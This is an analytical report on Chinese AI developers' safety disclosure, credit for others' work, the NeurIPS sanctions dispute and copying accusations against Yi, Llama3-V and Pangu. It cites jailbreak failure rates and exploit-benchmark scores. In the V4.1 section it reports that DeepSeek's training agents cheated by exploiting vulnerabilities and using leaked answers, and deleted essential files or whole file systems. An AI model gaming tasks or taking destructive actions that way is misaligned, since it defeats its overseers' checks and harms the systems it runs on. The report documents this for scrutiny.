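
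The reviewers also asked about distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. In January 2025, the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of using it. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the supplement, the team writes that it trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. The team denies deliberately adding such text in the last phase of this training.

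Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall said that he could not be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested DeepSeek's method would work without OpenAI's examples. Even if copying was unnecessary, it could still have happened, and settling the matter would require inspecting the data, which DeepSeek did not publish. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from December 2025, quotes the supplement's account of the data but still gives DeepSeek zero for disclosing how it acquires data.

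DeepSeek was more open about the models it had knowingly built on. It made several smaller models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama on 800,000 samples, most of them from R1, and it cited both families in the supplement. One is called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so anyone who downloads it can see that it derives from both R1 and Qwen.

### How much did the review change?

DeepSeek must have done some of this work after it released R1. It took several benchmark scores from a public Stanford website in April 2025, and Anthropic did not release Claude 3.7 Sonnet until late February. This timing and Gibney's account of the reviewers' comments are fairly strong evidence that the review led DeepSeek to publish safety results, and perhaps to run some of the tests.

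DeepSeek may already have had some of the other safety results that reviewers wanted. It describes its 1,120 questions as an internal tool for monitoring the model's safety, and a company that runs a chatbot in China needs to know what the chatbot will say. If so, the reviewers were partly asking for results that DeepSeek could easily supply. Their influence also didn't last, since DeepSeek published no safety results with its V3.2 model in December 2025, when no reviewer was asking for them.

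One AI governance researcher thought *Nature* should have asked for more, and published a critical commentary in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, which they explained in a blog post, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*. The researcher objects that the main paper covers its training data in a single sentence. The 83-page supplement gives the quantities of mathematics and code, but not where they came from, how DeepSeek collected them or whether it had the right to use them. The paper also leaves out who would be responsible if R1 produced something harmful.

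The researcher calls the safety evaluation thorough but static, because a fixed set of questions cannot capture how real attackers adapt. This is partly unfair, since the jailbreak test does imitate attackers and produced DeepSeek's worst result. But the 2,232 templates were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can read a refusal and try something else, so the true failure rate under attack could be even higher than 85.9%.

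The commentary recommends that authors document their data in a standard form and that independent auditors examine the models. *Nature* could make the documentation a condition of publication, but an audit would need much more cooperation from the company.

### What conference ethics rules cover

Few AI developers submit papers on their flagship models to *Nature*. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers and have their own ethics rules. NeurIPS has a code of ethics and requires authors to attach a completed checklist to each paper. Authors must state whether they have credited the creators of the code, data and models they used and respected the licences. They must also state whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of any model with a high risk of misuse, such as a language model.

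The checklist questions are similar to the credit and restraint norms, but the organisers enforce them lightly. They can reject a paper that lacks a checklist and send a troubling paper to ethics reviewers, but an author who answers "no" and gives a reason may still get the paper accepted.

The rules also apply only to submitted work. A company that uploads a model to Hugging Face and never sends a paper to NeurIPS doesn't have to complete the checklist. Even a company that does submit may have released its model already, and the organisers can do no more than refuse the paper. For the 2026 conference, authors had to submit in May and would present in December, and a Chinese developer might release another model in that time.

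### NeurIPS turns to sanctions

The NeurIPS Foundation, which runs the conference, is based in San Diego and must obey American sanctions. On March 23, 2026 it published a handbook for that year's meeting in Sydney. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the handbook was the first to tie submissions explicitly to sanctions. It ruled out "services", including peer review and publication, for anyone representing a sanctioned organisation. It linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions. The Wire China, an online magazine, found that the tool's database included major Chinese telecoms firms and AI companies such as Megvii and CloudWalk.

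On March 25 the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's professional society for computer scientists, called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. Two Tencent researchers, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, declined senior roles at the conference. On March 26 the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an umbrella body for the country's scientific societies, condemned the organisers, complaining that the rule "introduces political hegemony into academic exchanges" (quoted in Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). CAST and the CCF also withdrew funding for Chinese scientists who wanted to attend, and CAST said it would not count papers from the 2026 conference as academic achievements.

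Researchers elsewhere objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on March 26 that she would not review papers for NeurIPS that year, although she had no connection with any institution on the list. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* also quotes Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, who thought the policy as first written would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

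On March 27 the organisers apologised on X. They blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, replaced the link and rewrote the text. They said the corrected policy matched that of earlier years.

### A search tool and a shorter list

OFAC keeps several lists, and a company's legal position depends on which one it is on. The strictest is the list of Specially Designated Nationals. The US government freezes the American assets of everyone on it and forbids Americans to do almost any business with them. A separate list covers companies that the government links to China's military, including Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii. Americans may not trade in these companies' shares, but the listing doesn't forbid them to review an employee's paper.

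The search tool returns results from both, so The Transmitter describes it as covering more restrictions than NeurIPS must follow. A researcher who searched for "Huawei" would have found a match and wrongly concluded that the law barred Huawei from the conference.

The organisers said they had meant only the Specially Designated Nationals list, which they described as aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. That description understates the list's relevance to China, since Tang puts the number of Chinese entities on it at about 873. Huawei's researchers could submit again after March 27, but the corrected policy still excludes some Chinese organisations, regardless of what their researchers have written.

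It is also debatable whether peer review is a "service" that sanctions forbid. The question came up two decades earlier at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional body that publishes many journals. OFAC had ruled that journals needed government permission to edit papers from countries under embargo. In 2004 it reversed the ruling, so the IEEE could keep reviewing and copy-editing papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. That decision concerned authors in embargoed countries, so it doesn't settle what NeurIPS may do for a company that OFAC has listed by name. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, suggested that the NeurIPS organisers should at least have told researchers whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption.

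### Huawei and the IEEE in 2019

In 2019 the IEEE had a dispute much like the one at NeurIPS. That May, the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology. Reviewers see technical work before it is public, and the IEEE worried that showing such work to Huawei employees might count as an export, so it told editors to stop using them as reviewers. They could still submit papers and attend conferences. Chinese academics protested, and the CCF suspended cooperation with the IEEE's Communications Society. Within a week the Commerce Department had clarified the rules and the IEEE had lifted the restriction.

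In both disputes, an American organisation read the law too broadly and then retreated within days. The retreats are weak evidence of Chinese influence, because neither organisation had to break the law or give up anything it valued. But the protests gave both a reason to check quickly what the law required.

NeurIPS also had more to lose by 2026. It received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025, up from just under 9,500 in 2020, and depends on researchers to review them. An analysis by AI World, which tracks the industry, found that China overtook the United States that year in papers presented at the conference and that Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. If most authors in China had joined the boycott, NeurIPS would have lost a large part of its programme and many of its reviewers.

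### Why a conference paper counts in China

Computer scientists value papers at leading conferences at least as highly as journal articles, whereas in most sciences journal articles matter more to a career. The China Computer Federation (CCF) grades international conferences and journals as A, B or C, and gives an A to NeurIPS, which is run by an American foundation. Many Chinese universities consult these grades when they award doctorates, hire and promote, so NeurIPS reviewers help decide who becomes a professor in China.

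Chinese institutions, however, decide how much a NeurIPS paper counts in China, and they can change their minds. The Wire China reported in April 2026 that CAST still refused to count papers from that year's conference, despite the apology. CAST's decision covered only its own assessments, so a university could still count them. But a scientist who had overseen reviewers as a NeurIPS area chair said that many of his peers would stay away because they feared a paper there would seem "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Another researcher hadn't decided whether to stay away, partly because his co-authors worked in different regions and for different employers.

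Both spoke before the May deadline, so their comments are evidence of nervousness, not of how many people stayed away. An author with collaborators abroad may also find it hard to withdraw a joint paper.

An example with invented numbers shows how much CAST's decision could matter. Suppose a NeurIPS paper brings its author 3 in recognition abroad and 4 in credit at home, and takes 5 in effort. The author gains 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 by writing it. If the credit at home disappears, the author loses 5 − 3 = 2 and will probably send the work to another conference, even if reviewers abroad think as highly of the paper as before.

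### A request and an exclusion

*Nature*'s reviewers could influence DeepSeek because DeepSeek was able to do what they asked. The incentive to comply with a venue's demand is again w × (b − a), where w is the weight a developer gives to the venue's approval, b is the approval for complying and a is the approval for refusing. With the invented values w = 5, b = 1 and a = 0, DeepSeek's incentive to add the safety results is 5.

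Under the first version of the NeurIPS rule, a researcher at Huawei would have had b = 0 and a = 0, so the incentive would have been 5 × (0 − 0) = 0, however much the researcher wanted to take part. Testing a model more carefully or crediting its sources would have made no difference, and the researcher could not have removed Huawei from an American list. The researcher could only have protested, changed jobs or published elsewhere.

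The two demands also looked different to bystanders. *Nature*'s reviewers asked about a particular paper, which gave no official body in China reason to feel insulted. The NeurIPS rule used a foreign government's database to exclude researchers by institution, so even those it did not exclude could see it as aimed at them. The rule also made foreign standards harder for Chinese scientists to defend at home. Lijun Wu, a Chinese researcher on the organising committee for NeurIPS 2026, wrote on the social network Xiaohongshu: "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." Acharya would expect an insider like Wu to bring a norm into China.

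Ties between Chinese and American researchers were already weakening. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that joint work on AI peaked in 2019. A professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that he now finds it very hard to attract any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. If professional training spreads norms, as Finnemore and Sikkink argue, fewer Chinese engineers will learn American habits of testing and disclosure by studying in the United States. Such training may never have mattered much at DeepSeek, whose V2 team had no returnees from overseas.

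In the weeks after the dispute, CAST and other national bodies approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss how to compete better with foreign ones. China has plenty of researchers to fill its own conferences. Researchers based there were corresponding authors on 40% of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, an American society, published in 2025. If Chinese institutions come to value a paper at a domestic conference as highly as one at NeurIPS, a young researcher could build a career without answering foreign reviewers. It would then be up to Chinese reviewers to ask why a model gives unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbroken questions.

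## Does criticism on model hubs and social media change what developers do?

People who post on X or on model hubs, the websites where developers upload models for others to download, can criticise a developer publicly but cannot block publication as a journal editor can. Developers accused of copying have still responded within days, and some have apologised. But since a newsletter criticised DeepSeek in December 2025 for apparently skipping safety tests, the company has published two long technical reports with no section on safety.

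### 01.AI renames two components

01.AI, a Chinese start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, put its language model Yi-34B on Hugging Face in late 2023. A user named ehartford wrote on the model's page that Yi had exactly the same architecture as Meta's Llama, except that 01.AI had renamed two tensors. A model's architecture is the arrangement of its parts, and a tensor is a labelled block of its weights. 01.AI had changed "input_layernorm" and "post_attention_layernorm" to "ln1" and "ln2". Anyone could check this by opening the files, and one commenter found that Yi seemed to run in software written for Llama once the names matched.

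Hartford thanked the team for an excellent model and asked them to restore the usual names so that tools built for Llama would work with Yi. Another user, chargoddard, had already uploaded a copy with that change, *Yi-34B-Llama*, which dates from November 6, according to Featherless' *Yi 34B Llama*.

Richard Lin, 01.AI's open-source director, apologised in the same discussion, promised to rename the tensors and said the team would review the rest of its code. He said engineers had renamed parts of the model during experiments and forgotten to change them back. By then the story had reached the Chinese press, where one commenter described widespread criticism of the company that week. According to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's AI large language model Yi used Meta's Llama architecture* (2023), 01.AI told Chinese outlets on November 14 that Yi drew on the best public results in the industry. The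 technical complaint in English may have worried 01.AI mostly because Chinese journalists picked it up.

01.AI had probably not done much wrong. Some commenters argued that Meta's licence covered Llama's code as well as its weights, and forbade using either to improve a rival model. Hartford replied that the licence applied to the trained weights, not to an architecture that Meta had published openly. Someone who had helped add Llama to Hugging Face's Transformers software library wrote that Meta's licence did not cover the library's code either. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*, Hartford calls sharing architectures normal.

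In February 2024, the *New York Times* described Yi as built on Meta's technology. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, then defended 01.AI at more length. It pointed out that Meta had not invented the features that distinguish Llama 2 from the original 2017 transformer design. Google researchers had introduced several of them, and a Chinese company, Zhuiyi Technology, had introduced rotary positional embeddings, which encode word order. Language models differ mostly in their training data, and 01.AI had assembled its own in English and Chinese.

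01.AI apologised for something that many specialists considered trivial. It also benefited from the correction, because matching Llama's format, which had become the standard, made its model work with more tools. The apology is therefore only moderate evidence that criticism changes what developers do. 01.AI's later actions are better evidence. It publicly thanked the Llama community and, two weeks after the *New York Times* article, published a technical report that openly described its architecture as standard. EleutherAI suspected that the bad press had prompted that wording.

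### American students copy a Chinese model

In 2024 developers in the West faced a similar accusation. On May 29 three young programmers, two of them Stanford undergraduates, announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. They claimed that it performed about as well as GPT-4V and Gemini Ultra and cost less than $500 to train, according to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*.

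On June 2, 2024, the GitHub user pzc163 posted a long list of similarities between a model by Stanford students and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up ModelBest had released in May. The two models had the same structure and configuration file, the text file that software uses to assemble a model, according to Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024).

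Similar files might only show that the students had reused some code, so ModelBest looked for stronger evidence of copying. According to China Daily, it found that Llama3-V, like ModelBest's own model, could read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts. Two teams would be very unlikely to develop such an unusual skill independently.

BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* also reports that someone subtracted one model's weights from the other's and found differences that averaged almost zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. The students would have got roughly this result by adding a little random noise to ModelBest's weights. However, both models started from Llama 3, so many of their weights might have been close anyway, which makes this evidence less convincing than the bamboo slips.

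Li Dahai, ModelBest's chief executive, made the accusation on social media on June 3. The Stanford students, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, had admitted the day before that the architecture was "very similar", according to South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. By June 4 they had apologised on X for not checking that the work was original and said they would withdraw the model. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) quotes them as saying that their partner, Mustafa Aljadery, had written the code. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, publicly condemned the affair, and Sun (2024) quotes him calling "fake it before you make it" an "ignoble product of Silicon Valley".

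The apology came about two days after the exposure and six days after the launch. The students had careers to protect and no business that depended on the model, so they had little reason to refuse to apologize.

The case also makes it hard to call the credit norm Western, because a Chinese company enforced it against Americans and a senior American academic took the company's side. Chinese state media then used the incident to disparage American research culture, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). They could use it this way only because their readers also thought copying without credit was shameful.

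### Huawei denies copying Qwen

Huawei did not apologise when it faced a similar accusation. It had released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on June 30, 2025. On July 4 the anonymous account HonestAGI posted a paper in English on GitHub, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which argued that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, according to zhangxinyue (2025).

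HonestAGI compared how the values of the weights were distributed in corresponding parts of each model, because the models differ too much in size to subtract one's weights from the other's. For the attention parameters, which govern how a model relates words to one another, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. The feed-forward layers, another main component, also looked alike. For comparison, HonestAGI examined the same layers in Qwen2.5-14B and an older Qwen model and found much larger differences, even though Alibaba had made both.

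HonestAGI concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, which means copying parts of an ordinary model to create the experts of a mixture-of-experts model and then training the result further. Huawei's documentation describes training on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. HonestAGI argued that even this training had not erased Qwen's fingerprint.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the claim on July 5. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab also described Pangu Pro MoE as the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips.

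The evidence is suggestive but not decisive. A correlation of 0.927 means little without knowing how often unrelated models match as closely, and a single pair of Qwen models is too little evidence for judging the feed-forward layers. HonestAGI also noted that Pangu has a different tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces. A company that wanted to keep what Qwen had learned would have had some reason to keep Qwen's tokenizer.

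Critics emphasized a line in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei said it had followed the relevant standards when referring to other open-source code, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. If so, the line may be a sign of compliance, since open-source licences commonly require people who reuse code to keep such notices. It shows that some of the code came from Alibaba, but it isn't evidence of where the weights came from.

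Huawei could have helped settle the question by publishing copies of the model saved early in training. An admission would have hurt Huawei far more than it hurt 01.AI, because it would have undercut Huawei's claim that its own chips could train a large model from scratch. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder noted that the Wayback Machine still had a copy.

### DeepSeek's missing safety tests

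When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, Shakeel Hashim wrote in *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in Transformer, that the model's documentation didn't mention any safety testing before release. He said it would be "extremely irresponsible" if the company had skipped the tests, but acknowledged that it might have run them and kept the results private.

Hashim thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, and he knew of few concrete cases of serious harm from DeepSeek's models, apart from some reported cyberattacks. He worried that a later model would cross a dangerous threshold without anyone noticing until it was too late to recall the weights. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their own models were close to being able to help novices develop biological weapons.

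This is a reasonable argument for testing every strong model, but the developer has little to fear from it. Hashim could not point to a victim or anything harmful V3.2 had done. The consequences he discussed were mostly political. He argued that DeepSeek's silence made it easier for American companies to justify cutting corners and strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China. DeepSeek had faced such restrictions for years, and one more set of test results was unlikely to get them lifted.

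### The V4 reports

In the first half of 2026, DeepSeek described its next models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The paper's table of contents lists no section on safety. Its main comparisons with other models cover knowledge, mathematics, programming, long documents and tool use, and none measures refusals, jailbreaks or help with weapons.

DeepSeek's team published many other evaluations. It compared V4's Chinese writing with that of Google's Gemini and had people judge 30 office tasks without knowing which model had done them. It also asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model, and 52% said yes. DeepSeek evidently doesn't mind publishing unflattering results when they concern the quality of its product. It estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning and reported that Claude Opus 4.5 did better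 on the hardest writing prompts.

DeepSeek was also careful to credit others' work. The V4 team cites OpenAI for a technique that stabilises training by limiting extreme values. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) names an earlier design called YOCO as the inspiration for a method that nearly halves the computation needed to process a prompt. A developer that ignored foreign norms altogether would have no reason to give such credit.

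The September report again has no safety section, but it includes three tests of a dangerous ability. CyberGym and SEC-Bench Pro measure how well a model handles software-security tasks, and ExploitGym measures whether it can turn known weaknesses into working attacks.

| Model | CyberGym | SEC-Bench Pro | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.7% | 30.9% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.3% | 56.4% | 5.4% |
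| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.1% | 62.8% | 15.3% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 84.5% | not given | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 84.5% | 74.3% | 33.7% |

V4.1-Flash succeeded 8.5 times as often as V4-Flash on ExploitGym. OpenAI's staff would have compared results like these with the danger thresholds in the company's safety framework. DeepSeek's team presents them as achievements, noting that V4.1-Flash set a new record for open models in cybersecurity. The team then encourages people, in one sentence, to use the ability responsibly, for example to find and repair weaknesses. With this, the team acknowledges that the model could do harm, but it doesn't say what score would have been too high for the model to be released.

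Criticism of V3.2 probably doesn't explain why these scores appeared. Two of the three benchmarks date from May 2026, and a high cybersecurity score can attract customers just as a high programming score can. A refusal test is less useful in marketing because many users find refusals annoying.

The report also gives safety information in a passage about managing the computers used for training. DeepSeek's team writes that its agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, frequently tried to cheat. Some exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities or found leaked answers, and others deleted essential files or even the whole file system. The team responded by restricting each agent's access to the machine and the network. Many safety researchers would want to read this candid account, but DeepSeek describes the behaviour as an engineering problem and doesn't discuss what it might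 do on a customer's computer.

Nine months after Hashim's article, DeepSeek was publishing more information relevant to safety, but not the results of the pre-release safety testing he had asked about.

### Why accusations of copying get answers

Anyone can look for signs of copying in published weights by reading the tensor names, comparing the numbers, or checking whether the model shares an unusual skill with the suspected original, such as reading bamboo slips. The weights don't show whether the developer tested the model for safety.

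An example with invented numbers shows how this weakens the critics. Suppose developers release 100 models, test 50 of them, and publish the results for 20. Of the 80 models without published results, developers skipped the tests for 50 and kept the results private for 30. A critic who accused developers of skipping the tests in all 80 cases would be right in 50 of them, or 62.5%. That justifies asking questions, but Hashim was wise to add a caveat, and a caveat makes an accusation easier to ignore.

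Silence about safety results would look worse if readers expected every developer with good results to publish them. Developers with the best results would publish first, and readers would then suspect the rest. Those with fairly good results would publish to avoid suspicion, until only developers with bad results or none stayed silent. This has not happened, probably because too few users choose a model based on its safety results, as Qwen's popularity suggests.

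Correcting the problem would also be harder for DeepSeek than it was for 01.AI. 01.AI had to rename two tensors, which a volunteer had already done. DeepSeek would have to test its models and publish the results. It has reason to hesitate, because the jailbreak results in its *Nature* paper gave rivals an unflattering figure to quote to customers, and a company that publishes nothing avoids this.

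American companies also tend to make easy corrections. In the same issue of his newsletter, Hashim described how former employees criticised OpenAI for writing about how to "safely develop and deploy" AI capable of improving itself. Transformer reported that OpenAI then added a footnote saying that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. OpenAI changed the text within days, but the footnote doesn't commit it to any particular test or delay.

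Copying also usually has an identifiable victim. ModelBest had a strong motive to examine Llama3-V and publicise what it found. When a developer skips a safety test, nobody in particular is harmed, at least until someone misuses the model, so complaining is left to journalists and researchers who have many other demands on their time.

Critics could narrow the gap by running the missing tests themselves, which open weights make possible. A published set of harmful answers would be much harder to dismiss than a missing section in a report. It would come too late to prevent the release, but it would give the developer a specific fault to fix in the next model, as Hartford's message did for 01.AI.

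Huawei's response suggests that the subject of an accusation matters less than how strong the evidence is and how hard it is to concede. HonestAGI's accusation was about credit, but the evidence was statistical and an admission would have been humiliating, so Huawei denied it. A safety complaint with solid evidence and an easy fix might well get a faster answer than HonestAGI did.

### What a model hub can do

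Besides hosting complaints, Hugging Face can remove a model that breaks its terms of use, and developers can require users to request permission before downloading. These measures work best before a model spreads. Hashim gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after its release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually removed, but copies still circulate widely. Even in the harmless case of Yi-34B, someone had independently uploaded a copy within days.

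A hub could instead require safety results before it accepts an upload. This would give it the kind of power that *Nature* had over DeepSeek's paper, but the hub could act before the weights are out. A fair rule would apply to everyone, including Meta and Mistral, whose published testing also had gaps. It would also burden hobbyists who upload small variants of existing models, unless the hub exempted them.

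A Chinese developer that disliked the rule could upload the same files to ModelScope, Alibaba's model hub. ModelScope could easily store them, but it would be less useful for reaching the foreign engineers who discuss and adapt models on Hugging Face and help make them famous. Moonshot, which released Kimi K2 as an open-weight model partly to build its reputation, would probably lose more by moving than a company that mainly serves Chinese ministries. DeepSeek might also hesitate to depend on a hub owned by one of its main competitors.

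Hugging Face is an American company, so removing a Chinese model could look political even if the reasons were technical. The NeurIPS organisers had this problem when they relied on an American sanctions database. Hugging Face would be more persuasive if it had published the rule behind the removal in advance and already enforced it against an American developer.

Criticism may influence developers more through convenience than through punishment. On the page for the renamed Yi, chargoddard notes that the model loads without "trust_remote_code", a setting that allows a model's own code to run on the user's computer. Many users would rather not take that risk, so developers have a practical reason to follow the standard format. Hugging Face could create a similar incentive for safety by letting users filter models by whether the developer has published test results. A developer that hadn't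 published any would then lose some downloads, even without press coverage.

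## What have Chinese developers promised, tested and published?

Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed an international pledge in May 2024 to look for severe dangers in its models, and DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a Chinese one that December. Yet by September 2026, nine leading Chinese developers had published a specific safety result for only 31 of their 857 models, according to a count by the American research firm SemiAnalysis. They may have tested many more without publishing the results. A company can also publish its results and still release a model with weak safeguards.

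### The promises of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, the sixteen signatories promised to look for severe threats by red-teaming, which means attacking their own models to find weaknesses, and to be open about what the models can and cannot do. Above all, they promised to set red lines, levels of danger that a model must not cross, and to plan what to do if one did. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all signed. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join, although the organisers had approached others.

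Seven months later the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, announced the AI Safety Commitments. The seventeen Chinese signatories also promised to red-team their models, be open about them and set up staff structures to keep them secure. Some of the wording is identical to the Seoul text, and Singer concludes that the text probably inspired the drafters directly. The timing and shared wording make this one of the clearer cases of a foreign norm being adopted in China.

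The drafters borrowed only part of the Seoul text. They wrote more about the security of data and critical infrastructure, and they added a line on suitable safety measures for open-source projects, which matters more to DeepSeek than to most of the Seoul signatories. They put much less emphasis on red lines, which were the core of the Seoul text. Singer suggests that officials did not want to appear to be overregulating again after the crackdown on technology companies. The signatories accepted much of the disclosure norm, promising to look for dangers and report them, but little of the restraint norm, since they did not promise to stop at any particular level of danger.

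China has done this before, according to Singer. It launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. He argues that an idea lasts longer in Chinese policy if officials can trace it to Chinese roots, much as Acharya would expect. The domestic version may also carry more weight with companies. A ministry-guided industry alliance led the work on the commitments. An earlier pledge from the same alliance helped shape binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so companies that sign such a pledge have some reason to expect it to become law.

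Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit in February 2025 and publish safety frameworks, as Western companies were doing. Ten months later, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba still had no public framework, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments a year and a half earlier.

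Western signatories have published more, although the quality is uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published or updated fuller frameworks, but that these have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, links the new frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. If it is right, Western companies needed more than one another's disapproval to keep their promises, and there is little reason to expect disapproval alone to work on Chinese companies.

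### What SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis reviewed models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the researchers could match a safety result to a specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6%. For nine of those, or 1.1% of all the releases reviewed, the result was available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

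For the remaining 13 releases, the developer had probably said something about safety but given no usable result. The researchers did not count general claims that a developer had evaluated a model or trained it to be safe.

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. They required a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They counted 741 models meant for products and 116 meant for research, and did not apply a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions.

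The last rule lowers the rate considerably. Suppose a developer releases a flagship in eight versions and publishes a thorough safety report on the largest. Under SemiAnalysis's rules, its rate is one in eight, or 12.5%, even though it has reported on the version that matters most. If every family had eight versions, the 857 releases would make up about 107 families. If each of the 31 results belonged to a different family, the rate would be 31 ÷ 107, or about 29%. Both assumptions are invented and the second favors the developers, but even so, about seven families in ten would have no published result.

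The rule is strict for good reason, because a result for one version of a model can be badly misleading about another. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a base model, but R1 did far worse against jailbreaks.

Counting only product models would raise the rate from 3.6% to just 4.2%, even if all 31 results were for those models. The long period probably matters more, because few people expected anyone to publish danger tests in 2021. The count also includes almost four years before the Chinese commitments, so we can't tell from the total whether the signatories published more after signing.

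The timing of the results is harder to excuse. Of the 31, 22 became available only after launch, including DeepSeek's safety results for R1 in *Nature*, and untested variants don't affect that proportion. Once the weights are out, developers can use late results only to warn people who already have a copy.

SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank the companies by their rates, because the companies name and number their versions differently. It also stressed that a missing result does not prove that no test was run. DeepSeek says in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and red-teaming, but it doesn't tie them to results for a named model, so the document is little help to a customer choosing between two models. CAICT also assesses Chinese models. For 2026 it invited companies to register for tests in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results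 afterwards, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

### A fair comparison with Western developers

SemiAnalysis gives no figure for American companies. Its rules would lower their rates too, because they also release small and specialised versions. It would be unfair to compare the 3.6% figure for all Chinese releases with the system cards that OpenAI or Anthropic publish for their flagship models.

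Comparing the main open-weight releases makes more sense. OpenAI published tests for dangerous capabilities with gpt-oss, while Özcan and colleagues had found gaps in what Meta and Mistral published. OpenAI, the most careful American company in this comparison, was well ahead of the Chinese developers. Meta and Mistral were not obviously better than DeepSeek, which published its safety results for R1 soon afterwards.

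SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities that covered cyberattack, biology and loss of human control. This finding is more damaging than the 3.6%. Counting flagships instead of variants would not change it, and neither would making allowances for early models, since a single release with such tests in 2025 or 2026 would have disproved it.

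### Grades from two indices

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), an independent panel graded eight Chinese and Western developers on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for superintelligence, governance and information sharing. No company scored above the C range. Anthropic came first, slightly ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all received grades in the D range, with Alibaba at D-minus. DeepSeek and Alibaba failed on safety frameworks.

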